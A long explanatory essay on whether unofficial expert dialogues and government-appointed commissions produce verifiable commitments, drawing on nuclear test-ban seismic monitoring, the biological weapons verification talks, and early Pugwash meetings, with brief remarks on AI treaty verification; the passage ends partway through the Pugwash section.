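# Whether independent expert dialogues close to governments can produce verifiable commitments on advanced technology

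## What a second-track dialogue is and what makes a commitment verifiable

A second-track dialogue, or Track 2 dialogue, is a series of unofficial policy talks between people from different states who hold no government office, usually with their governments' knowledge. The participants tend to be scientists, academics, retired diplomats and former military officers. American and Soviet scientists held such talks on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and American and Chinese experts have held them on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. The participants cannot bind a state, so anything they agree on is a recommendation. It becomes a commitment only when a government makes its own public promise, in anything from a political statement to a treaty. A rival government will then want to know whether it can check that the promise is being kept.

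### The tracks and where the name came from

In official talks, or Track 1, negotiators speak for their governments. One example is the negotiation of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes in detail. The American and Russian presidents agreed in April 2009 to negotiate it, and their teams finished the text in March 2010.

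In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials meet with outside experts but attend in a personal capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs many such meetings, gives the example of the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, in which think-tank experts, retired officials and active government and military officials met between 2004 and 2019. As an example of Track 2, NTI cites its own U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue, where specialists from the two countries look for ways to protect nuclear weapons from cyberattack.

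An expert commission differs from all of these because governments or an international body appoint its members and set its question. R. David Edelman, a former American official, took part for years in a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. He says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the members tried to anticipate where policy was going and to reach common understandings, and that governments could then take up some of the results or none.

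The boundaries between these forms are loose. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), found that the Track Two label covered people entirely removed from official life, people very close to their governments, and officials acting privately. It is usually worth asking who attended a meeting and whom they briefed afterwards, whatever the organisers called it.

The term "track two" dates from Davidson and Montville (1981), in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, an article in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. They thought that Americans and Russians could talk constructively about strategic arms limitation, among other things, though Montville recalled in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) that most of the article dealt with the political psychology of violent conflict. He also recalled that its definition of track two assumed that people respond to good will and reasonableness.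 In 1987 he tightened the definition, saying that track two is no substitute for official relations and that it helps leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the bargaining of a formal negotiation.

In arms control, each country usually assumes, as a cautious working hypothesis, that the others would cheat if they were sure they would not be detected, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Second-track dialogue began as an appeal to good will, but in arms control it has to produce commitments that still work without good will.

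### Two accounts of how unofficial talks work

On one account, unofficial talks generate policy options that officials cannot propose themselves. An official who suggests a concession may seem to be offering it, but a professor can suggest the same thing without that risk. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), describes closed meetings in which people try out "trial balloon" ideas and refine them before they enter the official process. Edelman makes the same point about deniability and adds that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, which Founders Pledge wrote for philanthropists, calls this work a "diplomatic subsidy".

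Participants in a second-track dialogue know what worries their own governments. They look for a formula both sides could accept and take it home, where an official adopts it. Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study, *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), gives an example from South Asia. India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile flight tests, a measure first discussed in unofficial forums.

The other account is about trust and information. People who meet over several years learn what the other side fears and intends, correct some of their mistaken assumptions, and keep a channel open when official contact breaks down. Kaye uses the term "socialization" for an early stage in which a small group of influential people learns a common vocabulary for security problems.

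There are reasons to be more careful with this account. Kaye found that some participants came away with a worse opinion of their adversary. Founders Pledge warns that a state can use the channel to plant false information, for instance by exaggerating its military capabilities. The organizers of the Brookings dialogue with China's Tsinghua University attribute its survival to mutual interest and say outright that the two governments do not trust each other.

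The two accounts also differ in the evidence they would lead us to expect. If a dialogue supplied a policy option, a historian may find the same idea first in the meeting's papers and later in a government's position. Trust leaves much less on paper, and participants have an obvious reason to overrate it. A defence ministry also cannot learn what is happening inside a closed building from the trust between two physicists. Information is more promising for verification, because experts can work out together what an instrument would have to measure and where it would have to be placed.

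### Five links between an expert agreement and a checked commitment

For a dialogue to end in a commitment that others can verify, five things have to happen:

1. The experts agree on a proposal.
2. The proposal transfers, meaning that it passes from the dialogue into a government's own position.
3. The governments commit themselves in public.
4. The commitment names something observable.
5. The parties accept the checking.

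Different people control each of these steps. The experts settle the proposal among themselves, but officials decide whether to read it, leaders and sometimes legislatures decide whether to commit, and armed forces and security services strongly influence whether foreign inspectors may visit. Success with one group is therefore weak evidence of success with the next, and there are cases of failure at every step from one group to another.

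Second-track dialogues often fail to transfer their ideas to governments. George Shultz, US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s, admitted in his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he was often leery of such efforts. More than once he had his officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an unofficial initiative. In South Asia, Kaye found no established way to pass ideas to officials beyond informal, ad hoc contacts.

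Governments can also sign a commitment without ratifying it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). As of a 1988 Office of Technology Assessment report, the US Senate had still not consented to ratification, although both countries considered themselves obliged to respect the limit.

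The 2002 Moscow Treaty was a full commitment, but almost nothing in it was observable. The United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each. As the Congressional Research Service points out, they never agreed on which warheads counted, so each side declared its own number. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, so neither party could comply with the treaty or break it before then.

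Governments can fail to agree on checks even when everyone knows what to look for. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests in part because Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, which are visits by foreign inspectors to the place where the restricted activity happens.

Even if each of the five links holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The 80% is an invented figure and, judging by Kaye and Shultz, probably too high for transfer.

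### Monitoring, verification and the judgement of compliance

Monitoring is the collection of data on what a state does. Much of this data comes from national technical means, which are the monitoring state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used without entering the other state's territory. On-site inspections and data exchanges add detail. Verification means comparing the data with the agreed rules to judge whether the state is keeping its commitment. Government officials then have to decide whether to call the conduct a violation and what to do about it.

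Sources define monitoring and verification slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service treats verification as a process with five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. It describes evaluation as essentially political, because leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" to mean gathering data and includes the political judgement in "verification". The United States divides the work between institutions. When a president submits a treaty, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification, while the intelligence community will probably write a monitoring assessment at the Senate's request.

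The 150-kiloton limit shows why data alone may not settle whether a country has broken a commitment. In the 1980s the US government proposed an on-site measuring system called CORRTEX, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of 1.3. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons could give a reading as high as 195 kilotons (150 × 1.3), and a reading of 150 could come from an illegal test of 195. Analysts can estimate how likely each explanation is, but neither their analysis nor a better instrument can determine how likely a violation has to be before a president should accuse another country of one.

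### How much checking is enough

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so governments have had to decide how much verification is enough. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective verification", which would also catch violations that did only political harm. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the two standards differed much in practice. While defending a missile treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to that administration, promised high but not perfect confidence of detecting any militarily significant deployment, which is close to the older standard.

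Whether a given chance of detection is adequate depends heavily on how many violations a cheat needs. Suppose each violation has a 30% chance of detection and the cheat needs five, such as five test explosions to perfect a warhead. If the detections are independent, all five violations escape with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 83%. In general, with a detection chance *p* and *n* violations, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

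| Violations the cheat needs | Chance of detecting at least one (*p* = 30%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

If a cheat needs only one violation, the same sensors have just a 30% chance of detecting it. Limits on stockpiles or on long test programmes are near the bottom of the table. A ban on a single event is at the top, and a rule against any one AI training run above a set amount of computation would probably be there too.

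The assumption to worry about is that detections are independent, because a state that has found a good way to hide one test will presumably hide the others in the same way. Suppose its method has a 50% chance of defeating the sensors completely, and that otherwise each test has a 60% chance of being detected. The average chance per test is still 30%, but the chance of catching at least one of five falls from 83% to about 49%. The formula also assumes that someone is looking in the right place. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how international nuclear inspectors worked for years under a system that was built around the facilities states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. At a site that nobody watches, *p* is zero, so additional violations there do not make detection more likely.

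The chance of detection must also be high enough to deter cheating, and how high depends on the stakes. The Office of Technology Assessment compares a treaty to a frozen river that each side has promised not to cross. If the water is deep and the far bank holds nothing of value, even fairly thick ice will keep people off, but if the water is shallow and the far bank holds a great prize, the ice must be very thin. As a rough illustration, suppose a cheat who escapes detection wins a prize and one who is caught suffers a penalty. With an 83% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile on average only if the prize is worth more than about five times the penalty. With a 30% chance, the prize need only be worth a little under half the penalty.

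More sensitive sensors or more suspicious analysts would raise more false alarms. Smaller explosions are harder to tell from natural earthquakes and industrial blasts, and there are many more earthquakes and blasts of that size. If analysts wrongly flag 1% of innocent events and 100 such events happen in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 events, they should expect ten false alarms a year. Each one may lead to an inspection that the host resents or an accusation that turns out to be wrong, and leaders who have seen several false alarms will be slower to act on a real one. Analysts who demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm will miss more real tests. This is also harmful because, as The Foreign Service Journal observes, a state that wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to prepare other defences against it.

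Technical work can improve this trade-off but cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a Lawrence Livermore paper in *Science*, concluded that even extensive networks of seismic stations inside the monitored country could not guarantee the identification of every underground explosion, and left the acceptable level of risk to political and military judgement. That judgement changes over time. In 2002 US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed verification of the Moscow Treaty, because he thought neither side had an interest in evading it. Hostile governments want far more verification, but they are also the least willing to admit each other's inspectors.

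Verification has to be acceptable to governments as well as effective. For AI, Baker argues that it must catch violators quickly without exposing so many industrial or state secrets that governments refuse it. One approach is to start small. The Office of Technology Assessment sketched a treaty that would begin by banning nuclear tests above 10 kilotons, a limit nearly all experts thought they could monitor well. The parties would then build a network designed to detect tests as small as 1 or 2 kilotons and lower the limit as they gained experience. Baker similarly finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. If that is the usual path, a dialogue that secures only a modest, partly checkable promise may still be useful.

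Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. The records of expert commissions can show what specialists agreed and whether governments adopted their wording. Histories of unofficial talks can trace an idea from a meeting to a minister, though they seldom settle whether the minister would have adopted it anyway. Joint field experiments test whether a measurement works and whether a host will let foreigners make it. Cases of deception show what friendly contact can miss. Comparisons across many dialogues give some sense of how often such talks achieve anything, which a single famous success cannot. Evidence on funding and control shows who could have vetoed a question or a conclusion. Technical studies of AI can establish what inspectors could check, but only the record of actual AI dialogues and negotiations can begin to show whether any government would let them.

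## Expert commissions on nuclear testing and biological weapons

Governments should be more willing to listen to an expert commission than to an unofficial dialogue, because they asked for the commission's advice. Technical agreement between rivals should therefore be most likely to lead to verified commitments when it comes from such a commission. Governments set up one commission in 1958 and another that lasted from 1976 to 1996 to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and a third to study biological weapons in 1992 and 1993. All three produced an agreed report, but only the second led to a monitoring system that exists today.

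### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union wanted a test ban before controls, while the United States wanted controls first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study the controls. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that from the outset Moscow saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington saw them as a study of whether a treaty was feasible.

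The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to the letters printed with the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958), the two governments had arranged it in an exchange of notes. The experts were to study how to detect violations of a possible suspension of tests, and they reported to their own governments.

Each government chose its own delegates. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American team had one opponent of a test ban (Ernest Lawrence), one moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a neutral chairman (James Fisk). The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which also included a senior diplomat. Both sides had to agree to every conclusion.

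The experts had little trouble with tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were much harder, because a deep explosion leaves only seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes make those too. The experts relied on P-waves, the fastest kind, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. Checking this "first motion" was the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and it works only if a station records the start of the wave clearly above the background noise.

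The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. Three designs were on the table:

| Design | Control posts | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110, plus existing earthquake stations | 1 kiloton |
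| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 on land and about 10 ships | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

The American figure came from requiring that five stations record a clear first motion. The Western experts refused to rely on existing Soviet earthquake stations because a technician could reverse the recorded first motion by switching a few wires, which would make an explosion look like an earthquake. Both sides finally recommended a system based on the British design, with about 180 posts. Each land post would have an array of about ten seismometers.

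This would still leave between 20 and 100 unidentified events a year of 5 kilotons or more, and only an on-site inspection could identify them. The conference accepted inspections in principle but could not agree on who would order them. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet side wanted a control commission to decide each case, with every member holding a veto.

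For the Soviet Union this was already a large step. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA released in 1993, lists three political concessions that the Soviet experts made: they accepted sampling flights over their territory with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with 30 or more staff each, and the principle of inspection. Scoville concluded that Moscow did not plan to test in secret during a moratorium and would openly abandon an agreement before risking exposure. In 1961 the Soviet Union did openly resume testing, though with a long series that it had clearly been preparing for some time. The technical talks had given Scoville a good idea of whether Moscow would cheat, but they had not warned him when it would resume testing.

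### How the agreement came apart

The report's numbers held up for about four months. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series, but only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 20), gave data good enough to test the Geneva system. Officials discussed the results in Washington at the end of December. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the main finding, that the Geneva experts' conclusions about 5-kiloton events applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones. Fisk, who had led the American experts, explained that the problem was identifying explosions and that detection had changed little. He also warned that further tests might move the figures in either direction.

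The underlying correction was small. The new signals had about 60% of the expected amplitude. Each unit of seismic magnitude represents a tenfold change in amplitude, so this is a difference of about 0.2 units. American seismologists accordingly lowered their estimate for Rainier from 4.25 to 4.06, each with an uncertainty of 0.4.

A drop of 0.2 in magnitude should add only moderately to the number of earthquakes that could be confused with explosions, by a factor of about 1.6, since each full unit brings in roughly ten times as many. Yet on 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the number of earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion might be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had thought. Most of that increase must have come from other revised estimates. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes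 a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100.

The second blow was decoupling, a theory of how to muffle an underground explosion. Scientists at the RAND Corporation had developed it at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban. In an ordinary underground test, the weapon sits tight against the rock, and the blast crushes and permanently deforms the rock, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so the pressure there is low enough that the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. That pressure depends roughly on the energy per unit of volume, so at a given depth a bomb ten times as powerful needs about ten times as much excavated space.

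Albert Latter of RAND calculated that setting off a bomb in an underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An explosion of 300 kilotons, 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would then look like one of about 1 kiloton. In March 1959, a US panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely. Chemical explosions in cavities the following year supported the idea, with a factor below 300. Such cavities proved hard to make. An American project planned one for an explosion of just 100 tons at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 had spent more than that without starting construction.

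Soviet negotiators made the understandable but mistaken complaint that a country serious about an agreement would not spend money on ways to evade it.

Verification has to work against a state that is trying to evade it. Teller and other critics claimed that the 1958 conference had ignored deliberate evasion, but according to Scoville, the experts considered some methods, including falsified seismic records and shielding that would hide an explosion's radio signal. Decoupling entered the debate only after the conference.

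The Berkner panel also proposed ways to improve detection. With 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, analysts could average out more of the background noise and make the signal about three times clearer. In theory, this more than made up for a signal that was 40% weaker. Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98% of 1-kiloton events. But the Soviet Union would have to accept more equipment on its territory, which was itself a political demand.

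### Two formulas for the same explosions

The Soviet government refused for most of 1959 to discuss the new data. Its seismologists met the Americans and British that November in Technical Working Group 2, but the three delegations could not agree on what the instruments had recorded. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and the new American results as mere views. His colleagues argued that the American seismographs did not match the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no existing instrument did, including the Soviet ones.

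They also disagreed about which readings to use. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, because a layer in the upper mantle spreads them out. The Soviet seismologists left out readings from this "shadow zone" as unreliable, and the Americans kept them. For the Blanca explosion this helped produce an average magnitude of 5.1 on the Soviet side and 4.8 on the American side. Barth gives the formulas that each delegation fitted to the data, where *M* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons:

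- American: *M* = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*

The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the delegations nearly agreed about large explosions. At 1 kiloton they differed by 0.55 magnitude units, which by the rule of thumb above means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes on the American line. The Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year above the 1-kiloton level, while the Soviet side first counted 7,400 and later 3,000. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000.

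Barth found from the verbatim records that every scientist took his own country's side. He found no evidence that the Soviet experts disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its experts to stress disagreement. Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, argued together that the decoupling theory was sound. The science was uncertain enough for each delegation to believe what suited its government. The group ended with three separate national statements and handed the dispute back to the diplomats. The US State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* also found the system's capability very hard to estimate below about 20 kilotons, even without decoupling.

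Later evidence strongly contradicted the American pessimists. Romney had expected that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the number was approximately zero by the early 1970s. Romney had also estimated that there were about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, but the modern figure is about 7,500.

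Some of the errors could be found only by testing. In December 1961 a 3-kiloton American explosion in salt, called Gnome, produced larger signals than the 5-kiloton Logan test had in softer rock, which was good news for monitoring. But analysts placed Gnome about 130 kilometres down, when its true depth was about 350 metres, and so would have classed it as an earthquake. The test showed that the same yield could produce quite different signals in different kinds of rock, and that location estimates needed regional corrections.

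Nobody built the network of monitoring posts proposed at Geneva in 1958, and the partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests. The Berkner panel's research programme did go ahead, with the recommended budget of about $18 million a year. Before 1960, US support for basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva posts.

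### Twenty years of the Group of Scientific Experts

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva until 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left the last meeting convinced that one-off sessions would achieve nothing. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. Sweden proposed such a group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts.

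The group had a narrow mandate to specify an international monitoring system of seismic stations, communication links and data centres. Its members did not have to decide whether the system would be good enough to verify compliance with a treaty, the question that had divided the experts of 1959.

Governments sent the members, most of them seismologists. Experts from 21 member states and six invited countries attended one or more of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined. The group reported directly to the conference (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019), which takes decisions by consensus, so any major power could have blocked the work.

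The group spent much of its time testing the system it was designing. It ran three worldwide trials:

| Trial | What the stations sent | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short measurements, such as arrival times and amplitudes, mostly over the weather services' network | Experimental data centres |
| 1991 | The same measurements and full recordings of the waves, over high-speed links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
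| 1995–2000 | Data from a prototype of the global network | One prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia |

In the first design, which used 1970s technology, analysts at each station read the seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex. By 1991 the group could move 3.1 megabytes of data a day, and the network now carries about 36 gigabytes a day. A detailed specification signed in 1978 would have made the telex system a treaty requirement.

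These trials did not need nuclear explosions, because earthquakes supplied the signals. The prototype centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events in just over five years, or more than 50 a day, whereas the experts of 1958 had worked from one explosion. The third trial also involved far more countries than had ever sent members to the group, 60 according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). In the second year of full operation, 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were sending data.

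The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1994. Under the negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, diplomats were to take the group's work into account. The transfer from experts to governments is unusually easy to follow in this case. The group's final report recommended steps for an orderly move from the trial to the treaty's own system. The prototype centre's software went to Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002, and many members of the group took jobs with the new organisation or became delegates to it.

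### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Its International Monitoring System is designed to have 170 seismic stations, about as many as the land posts in the 1958 plan. Fifty primary stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send it on request. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002) gives a total of 321 stations for the full design. NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that runs six of them, describes a network of approximately 300.

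Richards and Zavales put the primary network's detection threshold in Eurasia and North America at about magnitude 3.25. By their formulas for the two main test sites, that is roughly 0.15 kilotons in Nevada and 0.025 kilotons at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, for an explosion set tightly in rock. If decoupling the explosion in a cavity reduced its apparent yield tenfold, the figures would be about 1.5 and 0.25 kilotons. These are rough extrapolations, and detecting an event is easier than proving what it was. Still, decoupling, which seemed to threaten the whole idea of a ban in 1959, has become a problem of fairly small explosions.

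The system registered all six of North Korea's announced tests, from 2006 to 2017, including the first, which most estimates put below 1 kiloton. North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998 (von Hippel, 2025, *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*). Baker found no known major failure in the system's record. This is good evidence that the system detects tests by a state that makes little effort to hide them. It is weaker evidence that the system would detect a carefully hidden test, because a test that escaped every sensor would not be recorded as a failure.

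The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of these have not ratified it or have withdrawn, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The body in Vienna was still a preparatory commission in 2026, with the task of having the system ready for entry into force, according to CTBTO (2026). Until the treaty enters into force, the stations can detect a suspicious event, but no state can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty to investigate it. The 1958 conference had stalled over such inspections.

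### Biological weapons and the missing signal

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention as relying on national promises and voluntary exchanges of information. These failed to reveal a large secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed.

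In September 1991 the convention's members set up a group of government experts, called VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. Any member state could send experts, and the group worked by consensus under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as satellite surveillance, declarations of relevant facilities and monitoring of scientific publications, could be done from a distance. Others required visiting a site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install instruments. The experts considered what each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, how much money it would cost and what commercial secrets it could expose.

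In their report of September 1993, they concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that several could increase confidence to varying degrees, especially in combination. The report listed the options with their strengths and weaknesses. It gave no equivalent of the 5-kiloton threshold, because nobody could say what size of violation the measures would detect, or how often.

A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on nuclear testing. A nuclear explosion makes a physical signal that carries across continents, but a laboratory growing a dangerous microbe for a weapon may use the same fermenters and strains as one making a vaccine. Much of the difference between the two laboratories is intent, which no instrument can measure. A small sample can also grow into a large stock in a short time.

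False alarms are a serious problem when violators are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 facilities have relevant equipment and ten of them do banned work. An inspection that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would flag nine guilty facilities and about 100 innocent ones, so roughly 92% of the accusations would be false. Seismologists had a similar problem telling earthquakes from nuclear tests in 1959, but they could improve their methods by studying thousands of known earthquakes. Biological weapons inspectors have had very few confirmed programmes to learn from.

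The members nevertheless decided in 1994 to negotiate a binding protocol, and talks began the following year. By spring 2001 Tóth, who also chaired these talks, had a complete draft. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the general approach. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. Wasil and colleagues also cite concern about proprietary information as a reason for the refusal. The talks ended that summer without an agreed text.

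Supporters of the protocol argued that declarations, visits and the threat of an investigation would make a secret programme harder to run and more expensive to disguise, though they did not claim that visits would prove innocence. On business secrets, they pointed out that inspectors already visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that managed access allows a host to cover equipment or limit what visitors see.

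The second answer seems stronger than the first, because managed access had a working precedent, while nobody could show how much the protocol would raise the chance of catching a violator. But the American position also had a gap. A measure that cannot prove compliance may still be useful, and Washington offered no binding alternative that would check more.

In December 2022 the members created a working group in Geneva to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its topics. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but gave it until the next review conference, due by 2027. The convention still has no inspectorate.

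### What the successful group had

A measurable signal seems close to necessary, but it was not enough. The experts of 1958 and the later Group of Scientific Experts both studied seismic waves. The earlier body had seven weeks, data from one relevant explosion and no agreed way to revise its figures, so each new result looked like an attack on the agreement. The later group expected its methods to change, and no government had yet based a treaty on its figures, so it could treat a disappointing trial as a reason to redesign the system.

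Time alone does not explain the difference either, since diplomats and experts spent nearly a decade on biological verification, between 1992 and 2001. Governments ran some practice inspections, but these mostly tested whether a host could protect its secrets. Mock visits to legitimate factories provide little evidence of whether inspectors would recognise one that was making weapons.

The political decision is harder to credit to the experts. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980 without concluding one, and the Group of Scientific Experts kept improving its system for more than a decade before treaty talks resumed. The United States stopped testing in 1992. Von Hippel argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. If he is right, the group could make a ban easier to check once leaders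 wanted one, but had little power to persuade them to want it. Because there is only one success, and it came just after the Cold War, the effects of the technical preparation and the political opening are difficult to separate.

Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary throughout, gave it much of the credit for seismic monitoring being the most developed of the four technologies in the treaty's planned monitoring system. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits the record of trials. The other three technologies offer a partial comparison, since governments included them in the treaty without two decades of comparable testing. Once governments had decided to ban nuclear tests, they were willing to adopt less mature methods.

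## Unofficial talks before the 1963 test ban, the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal

Governments had asked for the Group of Scientific Experts' work and received its papers directly. Scientists who meet unofficially have no such mandate, so historians must reconstruct how their ideas reached a government, often from interviews given decades later. Admirers of unofficial talks say they contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. In all three cases, experts had discussed or published similar ideas before the governments agreed. To show that the experts influenced an agreement, a historian also needs evidence that their ideas reached the decision-makers, and that the decision-makers would probably have decided differently without them.

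### Pugwash and the smaller study group

The businessman Cyrus Eaton hosted the first Pugwash Conference on Science and World Affairs in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, with 22 scientists attending, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*. Two years earlier, a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for an end to the arms race. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other place to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Participants attend as individuals, though the Soviet delegates of that period had much less freedom than the Americans.

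Two Pugwash conferences took place in England in 1962. The one in Cambridge in August had about 50 participants and dealt with disarmament, while the one in London in September had about 200 and a much wider agenda. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) reports that everyone who went to both found the small one more pleasant and much more useful. Participants at the London conference told the organisers to hold only small, specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

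*Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) describes in unusual detail how participants exchanged ideas at these meetings. Donald Brennan, an American strategist, drafted the notes straight after the London conference, so they are more reliable than most recollections. He had gone with answers to some standard Soviet objections, including that foreign inspectors would learn where Soviet missiles were and help the United States target them. Brennan suggested putting the missiles on vehicles and delaying the inspectors' reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile moves at 30 kilometres an hour and an attacking warhead destroys everything within 5 kilometres. A report more than ten minutes old would then be of little use for aiming, but inspectors could still count missiles from day-old reports.

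Brennan tried this on several Soviet delegates, but only Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, clearly understood it. He thought the idea ingenious but not very important. Brennan also described a lock that would stop a local commander from firing a nuclear weapon without a code from headquarters. Three other Soviet delegates showed no interest. Artsimovich studied the sketch for less than a minute and objected that the headquarters would become a tempting target. He left with the sketches in his pocket, and Brennan was sure that he would take the ideas home. Brennan did not know whether Soviet weapons already had such locks. The notes record an American strategist passing ideas to a well-connected Soviet scientist, but not what happened to the ideas afterwards.

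Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow had also proposed a smaller Soviet-American group to study disarmament. By November 1961 the Soviet side had told the Americans it was committed to going ahead. Five people from each side discussed the plan one evening in Cambridge in 1962. The Americans included Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Henry Kissinger, who became US national security adviser in 1969. The American side suggested starting with the first stage of a disarmament programme and with ways of keeping the peace, and the Soviet members seemed content.

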